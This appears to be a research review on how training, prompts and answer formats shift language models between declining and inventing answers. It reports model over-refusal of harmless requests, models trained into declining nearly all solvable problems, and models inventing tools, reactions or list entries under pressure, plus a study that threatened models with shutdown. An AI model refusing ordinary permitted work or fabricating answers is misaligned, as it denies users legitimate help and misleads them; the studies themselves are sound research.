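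The rise in refusals between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also looks like a change of policy. The refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Both versions refused every prompt about the most dangerous proteins, so refusals in that group could not increase, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

Anthropic has since released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the *System Card* (2026) published with their release. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to approved users. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will block some harmless requests. Because the two versions are equally capable, a difference in refusals between them should come from the safeguards.

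A filter can also change which model answers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A researcher who missed this would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Opus 5.5.

Classifiers can trigger at very different rates on models of similar ability. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his commentary *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's, although he considers the two models close in general capability. He attributes the gap partly to Anthropic's decision not to train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and partly to looser rules about analysing source code.

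### Why safety refusals are weak evidence about tiers

Filters could still make hypothesis (b) appear true, because makers have a reason to guard their strongest models most closely. Anthropic, for example, gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it is more skilled at cybersecurity. A filter might then block a harmless question about computer security on a stronger model but allow it on a weaker one. Capability would then lead to more refusals, but through the maker's decision about risk, and only on subjects the filter covers.

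A model can become more willing to help even as the filters around it become more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests in its standard tests. In tests of software agents without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often, so it appears to have been more willing in general. Yet Anthropic temporarily gave its cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin, knowing that they were still blocking some harmless requests. A user who saw only the final replies could easily conclude that the model itself had become more cautious.

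Safety refusals are weak evidence about whether stronger models decline ordinary tasks. An online shop's model might refuse to file a complaint about weedkiller because the message mentions poison. That is over-refusal, but the same model might still file every message about a missing parcel correctly.

The separation may not be complete, since Son and colleagues found that safety refusals and admissions of ignorance partly overlap inside small models. To check whether safety training makes a model more hesitant on ordinary tasks, researchers would need to compare a developer's model tiers on such tasks before and after that training, with all filters off. The closest evidence here is CORE-100, which used everyday choices with no obvious safety risk. In that test, stronger models were generally less likely to identify obstacles that didn't exist.

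## How training sets the balance

The tests so far compare finished models, and makers seldom disclose how they trained them. Capability and willingness to decline can vary independently because they depend on different parts of training. Knowledge and reasoning skill mainly improve discrimination, the ability to tell questions the model can answer from those it can't. Post-training largely determines how sure the model must be before it answers.

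OpenAI's post *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which accompanied Kalai and colleagues' preprint of the same name, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

The two models got about the same number right, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If they knew roughly the same facts, the newer model must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. The newer model still answered too readily by one common standard, because its net score was −4, slightly worse than it would have scored by declining every question.

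The post shows that a small model can decline to answer often, and that two models with similar accuracy can behave very differently when they lack the answer. It doesn't explain how the two models' training differed, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

### Where invented answers come from

The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces invented answers to two causes, one in each stage of training. The first is statistical. Suppose we use a newly trained model to sort statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also make many errors when it writes freely:

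share of errors in its writing ≥ 2 × (share of statements it sorts wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid replies divided by the number of wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies. It is usually small after initial training, because training would probably have found any simple rescaling of the probabilities that improved the model's predictions. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements should therefore get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

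The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities in text, but it can't predict a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after initial training. The full theorem subtracts a correction from this bound, which shrinks from about 12 percentage points for a million examples to 1.5 for 100 million. More capable models avoid some other errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

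The second cause is that later training doesn't remove the habit of guessing, which most benchmarks reward. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that tuning models to do well on such tests teaches them to guess, and that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help while the main tests reward guessing. They therefore propose stating an explicit penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of established benchmarks.

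The theory concerns questions that have a true answer. On an impossible problem, a guess can't earn a point, but without a penalty it doesn't lose one either, so the scoring doesn't discourage guessing.

### Objections to this account

Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that all language models must hallucinate, noting that their own bound applies only to models whose probabilities match the training data. A program that used a calculator and a fixed list of known answers, and declined everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be of little use for most questions, so the practical issue is how many right answers a model must give up to avoid wrong ones.

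Another difficulty is defining an error. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defines truth only by the training source. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. The 2025 preprint avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid and erroneous from the start.

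The weakest part of the argument is the link between benchmarks and behaviour. The preprint shows that most tests reward guessing, but not that models guess for this reason. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. In its own example, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half the questions, so a developer can build a model that often declines to answer even while most benchmarks reward guessing. Experiments that change the training reward are better evidence of why models guess.

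### Rewarding only right answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For reasoning models, the score often depends only on the final answer. "I don't know" then never earns a point, so training tends to make it rarer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this pressure, applied across all the training problems, teaches a model to commit to an answer even without good grounds for one.

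Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of reinforcement finetuning on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told it in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They also had o3-mini turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones, for example by deleting a condition.

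In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version leaves out that the numbers start with 1, so more than one answer is possible. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Ordinary training made all four models decline fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it. None of the models had been very cautious to begin with.

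The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model a point for declining them. Wrong answers and needless refusals earned no points. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture.

| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Solved school problems (GSM8K) | Solved competition problems (AMC 2023) |
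|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The mixture restored the three larger models' lost caution and raised it far above its original level. It usually lowered accuracy on solvable problems by a few points, and by up to 10 points on the set of 40 competition problems. A larger share of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy further. When they made up half of the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

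Shi and colleagues take the results on factual questions as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The test can't show this, because all its factual questions were unanswerable and all its answerable questions were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on them. Shi and colleagues' manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations were faulty, so the training probably rewarded some wrong refusals.

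The drop under ordinary training matches the results of AbstentionBench, where reasoning versions of models abstained less than the originals. But OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, perhaps because reasoning helped them detect gaps in their knowledge. Since gpt-5-thinking-mini is also a reasoning model, the reward used in training probably matters more than whether a model reasons.

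### Training that leads to invented tools

Reinforcement learning can also make models invent tools. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required a particular tool, such as one that tells the current time in a certain village. They gave models either no tools or one irrelevant tool, with 296 requests in each condition. Another model judged whether the tested model had invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one in each reply.

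They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that require tools, once with written reasoning before each tool call and once without. They also tried two remedies on the version trained with reasoning.

| Version of the model | Errors with no tools | Errors with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
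| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training on school mathematics, which involved no tools, also raised both error rates, so overuse of a practised skill wasn't the only cause. The model also kept most of its general ability to follow instructions, as its score on a standard test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

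Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely tied to the increase. Their comparison supports this, but the version trained with reasoning also learned the tool tasks much better, so part of the difference may reflect how much the training changed each model.

Turning reasoning on in a finished model had a less consistent effect. When Qwen3 8B was given an irrelevant tool, reasoning raised its error rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tools, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more replies. But in Liu, Lin and colleagues' test, where the wrong tool's input fields matched the request, reasoning made the same model call the tool less often.

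The preference training taught the model to admit when a tool was missing and to use the tool when it was available. It also erased about half of the earlier gain on tool tasks, and the model still made more errors than before any training. Ross and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model avoided such a trade-off, which Yin and colleagues call unavoidable. Through preference training, it learned to invent fewer tools with no loss of correct calls.

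### Giving declining its own reward

A more direct remedy is to score declining separately from wrong answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards:

- **Two-way:** +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.
- **Three-way:** +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The three-way reward is the answering rule with a penalty of 1, so the threshold is 50%.

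During training, the model writes several replies to each question, and a formula compares them:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table applies the formula to three possible groups of four replies.

| Replies in the group | Advantage of declining (two-way) | Advantage of a wrong answer (two-way) | Advantage of declining (three-way) | Advantage of a wrong answer (three-way) |
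|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 1 declined, 1 wrong | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 1 right, 1 declined, 2 wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 0 right, 2 declined, 2 wrong | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Under the two-way reward, declining never scores better than a wrong answer. When no reply is right, every reply gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward, training encourages the model to decline questions it gets wrong more often than right, and discourages declining when the reverse is true.

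Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. These are the averages when the models answered from memory.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
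| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers, but models trained with it almost never declined. With the three-way reward, Llama gave 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, while Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones. The switch is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good.

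The researchers also varied the reward for declining, which changes how confident a model must be before answering has a higher expected reward than declining. For this test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B supporting documents and used only the set of questions it had trained on.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
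| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 eliminated about one right answer and more than seven wrong ones per 100 questions. Raising it again to 0.5 eliminated another six right answers but fewer than four wrong ones.

Teaching by example can cause much worse over-refusal. In one method, researchers trained a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. The resulting model declined 91% of school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, and solved 2%. The version trained with the three-way reward declined 3% and solved 85%, slightly more than before training.

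The three-way reward can also fail if the program that checks answers is too crude. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got none right. They attribute this to the checker's inability to recognise partly correct answers. If such a checker marks good answers as wrong, declining becomes the safest reply.

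A model may then be hard to recover, because once it declines in every reply in a group, all the rewards are equal and the formula provides no signal for changing its behaviour. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats this kind of collapse as a general danger of penalising errors while allowing a model to decline.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model state how confident it is and reward it for being accurate about this. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. One simple reward is:

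reward = y − (y − c)²

A model that is wrong after claiming 90% confidence scores −0.81, but it would have scored −0.01 if it had claimed 10%. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the true chance of being right, p. A model that reports its confidence honestly can expect p² points from answering, which is never negative. If declining scores zero, the model has no reason to decline, even when its confidence is very low.

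This reward therefore doesn't by itself make a model answer fewer questions, but it also doesn't stop the model from giving answers that are probably wrong. *KARL* (2026) makes the same criticism of ConfClip, a method that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones but gives the model no explicit way to decline. A shop could add that step itself, for example by sending its staff any message the model files with less than 75% confidence.

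### Designs from 2026

Newer methods try to set the reward for declining separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, first estimates a model's chance of answering each question correctly. Ignoring some adjustments, the reward for declining is 1 minus that chance. Declining earns 0.2 on a question the model would get right 80% of the time, and 0.9 on one it would get right 10% of the time. The method never treats the chance as lower than about 5%, so that the model doesn't stop attempting hard questions too early. It also changes the reward during training if the model starts to collapse into one behaviour.

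*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop at any point in its reasoning for a fixed reward, and a higher reward makes it stop more often. This could help with the failure Tsvilodub and colleagues observed, where models identified the missing information early but kept writing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to refuse and then clarify the problem. For example, a shop's model might decline to track a parcel and then explain that it needs an order number.

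### Can small models learn to decline?

In its post, OpenAI argues that small models may sometimes find it easier to know their limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in that language, while one that knows a little must judge whether it knows enough to answer. This argument works best when the model knows nothing about a subject. Small models also have partial knowledge of many subjects, and on those they too must judge well whether they know enough.

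Wei and colleagues applied the three-way reward to models of different sizes. The table shows results on the same set of questions before and after training, again with supporting documents.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% → 49% | 45% → 22% | 8% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45% → 38% | 45% → 16% | 10% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% → 50% | 38% → 17% | 13% → 32% |
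| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% → 57% | 44% → 19% | 8% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56% → 58% | 27% → 18% | 17% → 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% → 58% | 26% → 17% | 15% → 25% |

Before this training, the two largest models declined most often and gave the fewest wrong answers, roughly as the claim about capability predicts. Afterwards, the share of questions answered wrongly was similar at every size, and the 3-billion-parameter models declined more often than the two largest. When the 3-billion-parameter models answered, they were wrong about 30% of the time, compared with about 23% for the two largest. So small models can learn to decline, but they still know less or judge their knowledge less well.

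Other results suggest that small models are harder to train to decline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model barely learned to decline when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable.

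When the share rose to 30%, however, the same model declined about 90% of unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on solvable problems stayed near 49%. It seems to have had the ability but needed more examples. Its size may not be the only reason it needed more, because it was also a specialised mathematics model without instruction tuning.

Strong commercial models don't necessarily decline more often than weaker open ones. Wei and colleagues' averages over all four question sets imply that o3 declined fewer than 1% of questions and GPT-5 about 7%. Llama 3.3 70B declined about 21% before the extra training and 28% after it. GPT-5 gave more right answers than the trained Llama (65% compared with 51%), but also more wrong ones (28% compared with 21%).

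## How prompts, answer formats and system design shift the balance

An online shop that rents a model can't change the rewards used to train it, but it can change the instructions, the required answer format and the software around the model. Each of these can shift how often the model declines, and some also affect how well it distinguishes messages that have a valid answer from those that don't.

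### Instructions that forbid declining

Some businesses tell their models always to give an answer. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) measured how a strict version of this instruction affects 11 models from eight makers. Of its 291 tasks, 133 test whether a model declines questions that have no answer, 125 ask it to find errors in a draft solution, and 33 are ambiguous requests that call for a clarifying question. Each model attempted every task three times under each of several conditions, producing 67,221 scored replies.

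Kumar set out to study threats, such as a message that the model would be shut down. The threats alone changed accuracy by no more than about 3 percentage points. A closing instruction changed it much more, even when a harmless message replaced the threat. For the unanswerable questions, the instruction was to choose a letter from A to D and not to refuse or claim that information was missing.

| Model | Accuracy on all tasks, no instruction | With the closing instruction, no threat |
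|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | 78.6% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.8% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.9% | 64.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% | 82.4% |

More capable models did not hold up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at the same level, but Gemini lost 27 points and Sonnet lost 2. Claude Haiku 4.5, a lower-tier model, held up about as well as Sonnet, so the difference seems to come from Anthropic's training.

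The instruction didn't reduce over-refusal enough to make up for this. DeepSeek V4 Pro normally declined every unanswerable question. With both the instruction and a threat, it declined only 15.7% of them, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose by about one point. The threat probably contributed, because V4 Pro lost 30 points overall with both and 9 with the instruction alone.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher, who also compiled the test questions, though he has released the data and code. The instruction forbids the correct reply outright, so a model that picks a letter is following it, like the models that had to answer A or B to Góral and colleagues' sums. In the error-finding tasks, the instruction also claimed that the draft was correct, and a model might have relied on that claim. Milder everyday wording, such as "always be helpful", may have a smaller effect.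 Kumar also made 11 comparisons, so the smallest of the eight drops he counts as significant, 5.5 points for Gemma 3 27B (p = 0.015), could be due to chance.

### Instructions that permit it

Prompts can also make models reject more impossible problems. Yang and Wang added an instruction to nine of their pairs of mechanics problems, telling models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data and not to solve a flawed problem. Five Anthropic models together rejected 43 of 45 impossible versions with the instruction, compared with 18 without it. They rejected no valid version in either case. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two sets of runs were about a day and a half apart, and Opus 5's results varied a good deal over that period.

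All 14 models were also given a stronger prompt, which added the same instruction and let them report the problem as "flawed". With this prompt, they rejected 118 of 126 impossible versions, up from 82, but also wrongly rejected 16 valid versions, up from 5.

None of the seven best solvers rejected a valid version. With the prompt, Haiku 4.5, which could solve none of these problems, rejected four impossible versions instead of one, and three valid versions instead of none. Its Youden's J stayed at 0.11, so the prompt made it reject more versions without helping it tell valid from impossible. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine impossible versions, so the prompt only made it reject two valid ones. Nine pairs are too few to measure any one model, but a builder who gives a small model a warning written for a large one should check whether it starts rejecting valid cases.

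### A status that names the flaw

The answer format can have a similar effect without any instruction to check. Yang and Wang later retested four models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed". A model that chose "flawed" also had to pick a type of defect from a list and give a one-sentence reason. They ran the old and new formats over the same period.

| Model | Impossible versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Valid versions rejected | Pairs with both halves right |
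|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

Opus 5 improved a great deal with no visible downside. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also improved on balance, but they solved fewer valid problems. Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve and did one pair worse.

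Over-refusal explains only a small part of the lost solutions. The three models that did worse on valid problems solved 13 fewer between them, but wrongly rejected only three more. The other ten were wrong or missing answers, which Youden's J would not capture because it counts only rejections. For Opus 4.8, J rises from 0.30 to 0.93 even though the model solves five fewer valid problems. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the losses may be due to chance.

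The new format probably prompted models to look for flaws as well as to report them. In the first mechanics run, Opus 4.8 usually did not mention the flaws it missed. With the new format, it rejected every impossible version and matched Opus 5, which had been far ahead in the first run. An apparent difference in caution between two models can therefore depend partly on the wording of one field.

### Why a required field produces an invention

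Suppose the shop's software requires a "category" field with five permitted values. Many providers can enforce this format while the model writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the provider's software blocks any piece that would break the format. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 100%.

Take the request to sponsor a football team, and suppose the model would give 90% of its probability to "none of these", 4% to billing and 6% to the other four categories together. If the form has no value for "none", the software discards the 90%. Billing's share becomes 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, and if it leads the other four, a system that always takes the most probable option will choose it every time. The output is simply "billing", with no sign that the model had favoured another reply. (These numbers are invented, and a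 real model would spread them over several pieces of text.)

Asking a model to fill in a form can have much the same effect even when nothing enforces the form. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models social-media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text, then asked how people had reacted. The models answered in free text, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in a form that required a definite answer in every field. The table shows how often some of the models invented a reaction.

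| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of the form is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction unless the form required one. All nine open models, with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters, invented one every time under the strict form. Most also did so with the other two formats, so the form only partly explains their behavior.

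Adding an option to say that no valid answer exists solved the problem for GPT-5.5, partly helped Gemma 4 26B and barely helped most other open models. It made Haiku worse. Under the strict format, which lacked that option, Haiku ignored the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't answer. With the option added, it followed the format but invented a reaction 58% of the time. A shop's software would probably treat Haiku's prose as a crash, but someone would at least notice the crash.

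Small models mostly failed to answer "insufficient evidence" even when the software guaranteed that they could. Usman tested five open models with an enforced form that allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value. In about 200 trials, the models always filled in the sentiment, themes and typical reaction. They used "insufficient evidence" 12 times, each time for how controversial a post was.

The type of field matters too. In a second test, the form asked about a customer whose phone call had no transcript. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quote was available. Given the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals elsewhere weren't a general reluctance to answer.

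The results only partly support the claim about tiers. Only two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, used the way out reliably, and both are strong. But Sonnet 4.6 invented more than the lower-tier Haiku in all three formats. The study also comes from one independent author and uses artificial posts, with 40 trials in most cells.

Some prompts instruct models to give a value even when they can't find one. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs the model to fill any required field whose value it can't find with the form's default or, if there is none, the first value on the list. With the shop's list, that rule would send every message that fits no category to billing.

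### Minimum counts

A form can also demand too many answers. If the shop lets a message have several categories but requires at least one, the list can't be left empty. Barali and Paudel (2026) report in *Padding to k* that 7.7% of 9,542 forms collected from real software require at least one item in a list of this kind.

Eight open models received 558 real documents and were asked to list every item of a certain type, such as the requests in an email. When a document held fewer items than the form's stated minimum, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 34.5% to 55.4%, although nothing enforced the minimum. For one email with a single request, Qwen3.5-9B met a minimum of three by adding a background remark and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

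This is close to stretching, since most of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind. But it doesn't fit hypothesis (c), which predicts more stretching from small models. Within the Qwen3.5 family, a stated minimum shortened the 0.8B model's lists by 0.6 entries on average. It lengthened the lists of the larger models, by 0.6 for the 2B (too variable to distinguish from zero), 0.6 for the 9B and 1.2 for the 27B. Larger models were probably better at following the minimum, even when that meant adding false entries.

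Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but they then left out more genuine items. When the software enforced the minimum, 90.1% of lists contained padding. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this to 51.0%. The simplest fix is to set no minimum, though 34.5% of lists were still too long without one.

### Cut-offs, checks and rules in code

A builder can also let the model answer and then decide whether to accept the answer, for example by asking for a confidence score and accepting only answers above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the builder needs a sample of real messages that people have labelled, including messages with no valid answer in roughly the proportion the shop receives them. For each possible cut-off, the builder counts both kinds of error, weights each count by how serious that error is, and picks the cut-off with the lowest total.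 The builder then checks the choice on a second labelled sample.

A sample of only valid messages gives no information about how the model scores an answer that fits poorly. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) describes statistical methods that can guarantee that errors stay below a chosen rate, but such guarantees generally hold only for cases like those in the sample.

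A model can ask for help about as often as it should and still be poor at judging when it needs it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let seven models decide whether to search the web before describing a person, place or thing. Llama 3.2 3B always searched and Mistral Small 3.1 never did. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the questions, close to the ideal 39%, but scored 0.85, the same as without searching. It would have scored 0.94 by searching only where it helped, though no real system could quite reach that score because it relies on hindsight.

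Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of the six open models to predict which questions a model couldn't answer unaided. The classifiers generally predicted this better than the models' own reports did. A shop could try this with an open model, but most commercial services don't give access to activations.

A second option is a verifier, another model call that checks whether the proposed category fits the message. This is easier than choosing a category, because the verifier can reject one without finding a better one. Chen and colleagues' tests with word lists suggest that a verifier should be better at catching categories stretched to fit a message than at noticing that an unfiled message had a valid category.

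In an invented example, a model wrongly files 60 of 100 messages that fit no category, and a verifier catches 70% of these, leaving 18 misfiled. If the verifier also rejects 5% of a shop's 800 correct filings, staff must handle 40 more messages by hand. The verifier helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first model, which is a particular risk when both are the same model.

Ordinary code can enforce simpler rules. It can always reject an invented sixth category, but it can't tell whether the billing category suits a sponsorship request. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), 99.97% of GPT-5.4's replies were in valid JSON, a common machine-readable format, but only 48.6% were entirely correct. For a stricter test, the model could be required to quote the words that justify its choice, and code could check that they appear in the message. About half of the added entries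 in Barali and Paudel's study would have passed this check because they were real text from the document.

When an answer fails a check, many programs send the error message back to the model and ask it to try again. For Qwen3.5-9B, retrying when a list was too short raised the share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0%. If the document holds nothing more to list, a retry only adds pressure to invent items, so the shop should send the error message to its staff instead.

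### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Small models are cheaper and faster, so some builders combine them with larger ones in a cascade. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes a cascade in which the small model handles every case first. If its confidence is below a cut-off, the case goes to a larger model, which can also decline to answer.

Burleigh (2026) tested this in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* with 2,100 decisions about whether a pupil's explanation of a mathematics problem met a given criterion. Each small model gave a judgement and a confidence from 0 to 100. Signal quality in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgement had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with human experts is corrected for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

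| Small model → large model | Signal quality | Passed on | Agreement: small alone | Cascade | Large alone | Cost saved against large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → Pro | 0.68 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

Burleigh found no statistically significant difference between the first two cascades and the large model. The Gemini cascade fell short because Flash Lite used only three different confidence values, nearly all close to 100, so no cut-off could pick out most of its mistakes.

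The share of questions that a small model keeps also depends on the task. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) builds a set of plausible answers that should include the right one with a chosen probability, and passes the question on unless the set contains exactly one answer. With a target of 90%, the small Llama model kept 95.6% of the questions in an English reading test and none in two harder tests. This method also assumes that one of the options is right, so if none is, a set with a single answer means the small model confidently gives a wrong answer.

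The error rate of a cascade shows what it needs in order to work. Let d be the share of cases passed on:

cascade error rate = (1 − d) × small model's error rate + d × large model's error rate + C(large) − C(small)

The first two terms give the error rate if the system passed on the same share of cases at random. C(small) is the covariance between passing a case on and the small model being wrong about it. It is positive when the small model tends to pass on the cases it gets wrong, which lowers the error rate. C(large) is the same covariance for the large model, and it is positive when the cases passed on are hard for the large model too. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise finds that the gain over random passing depends on the difference between the two covariances.

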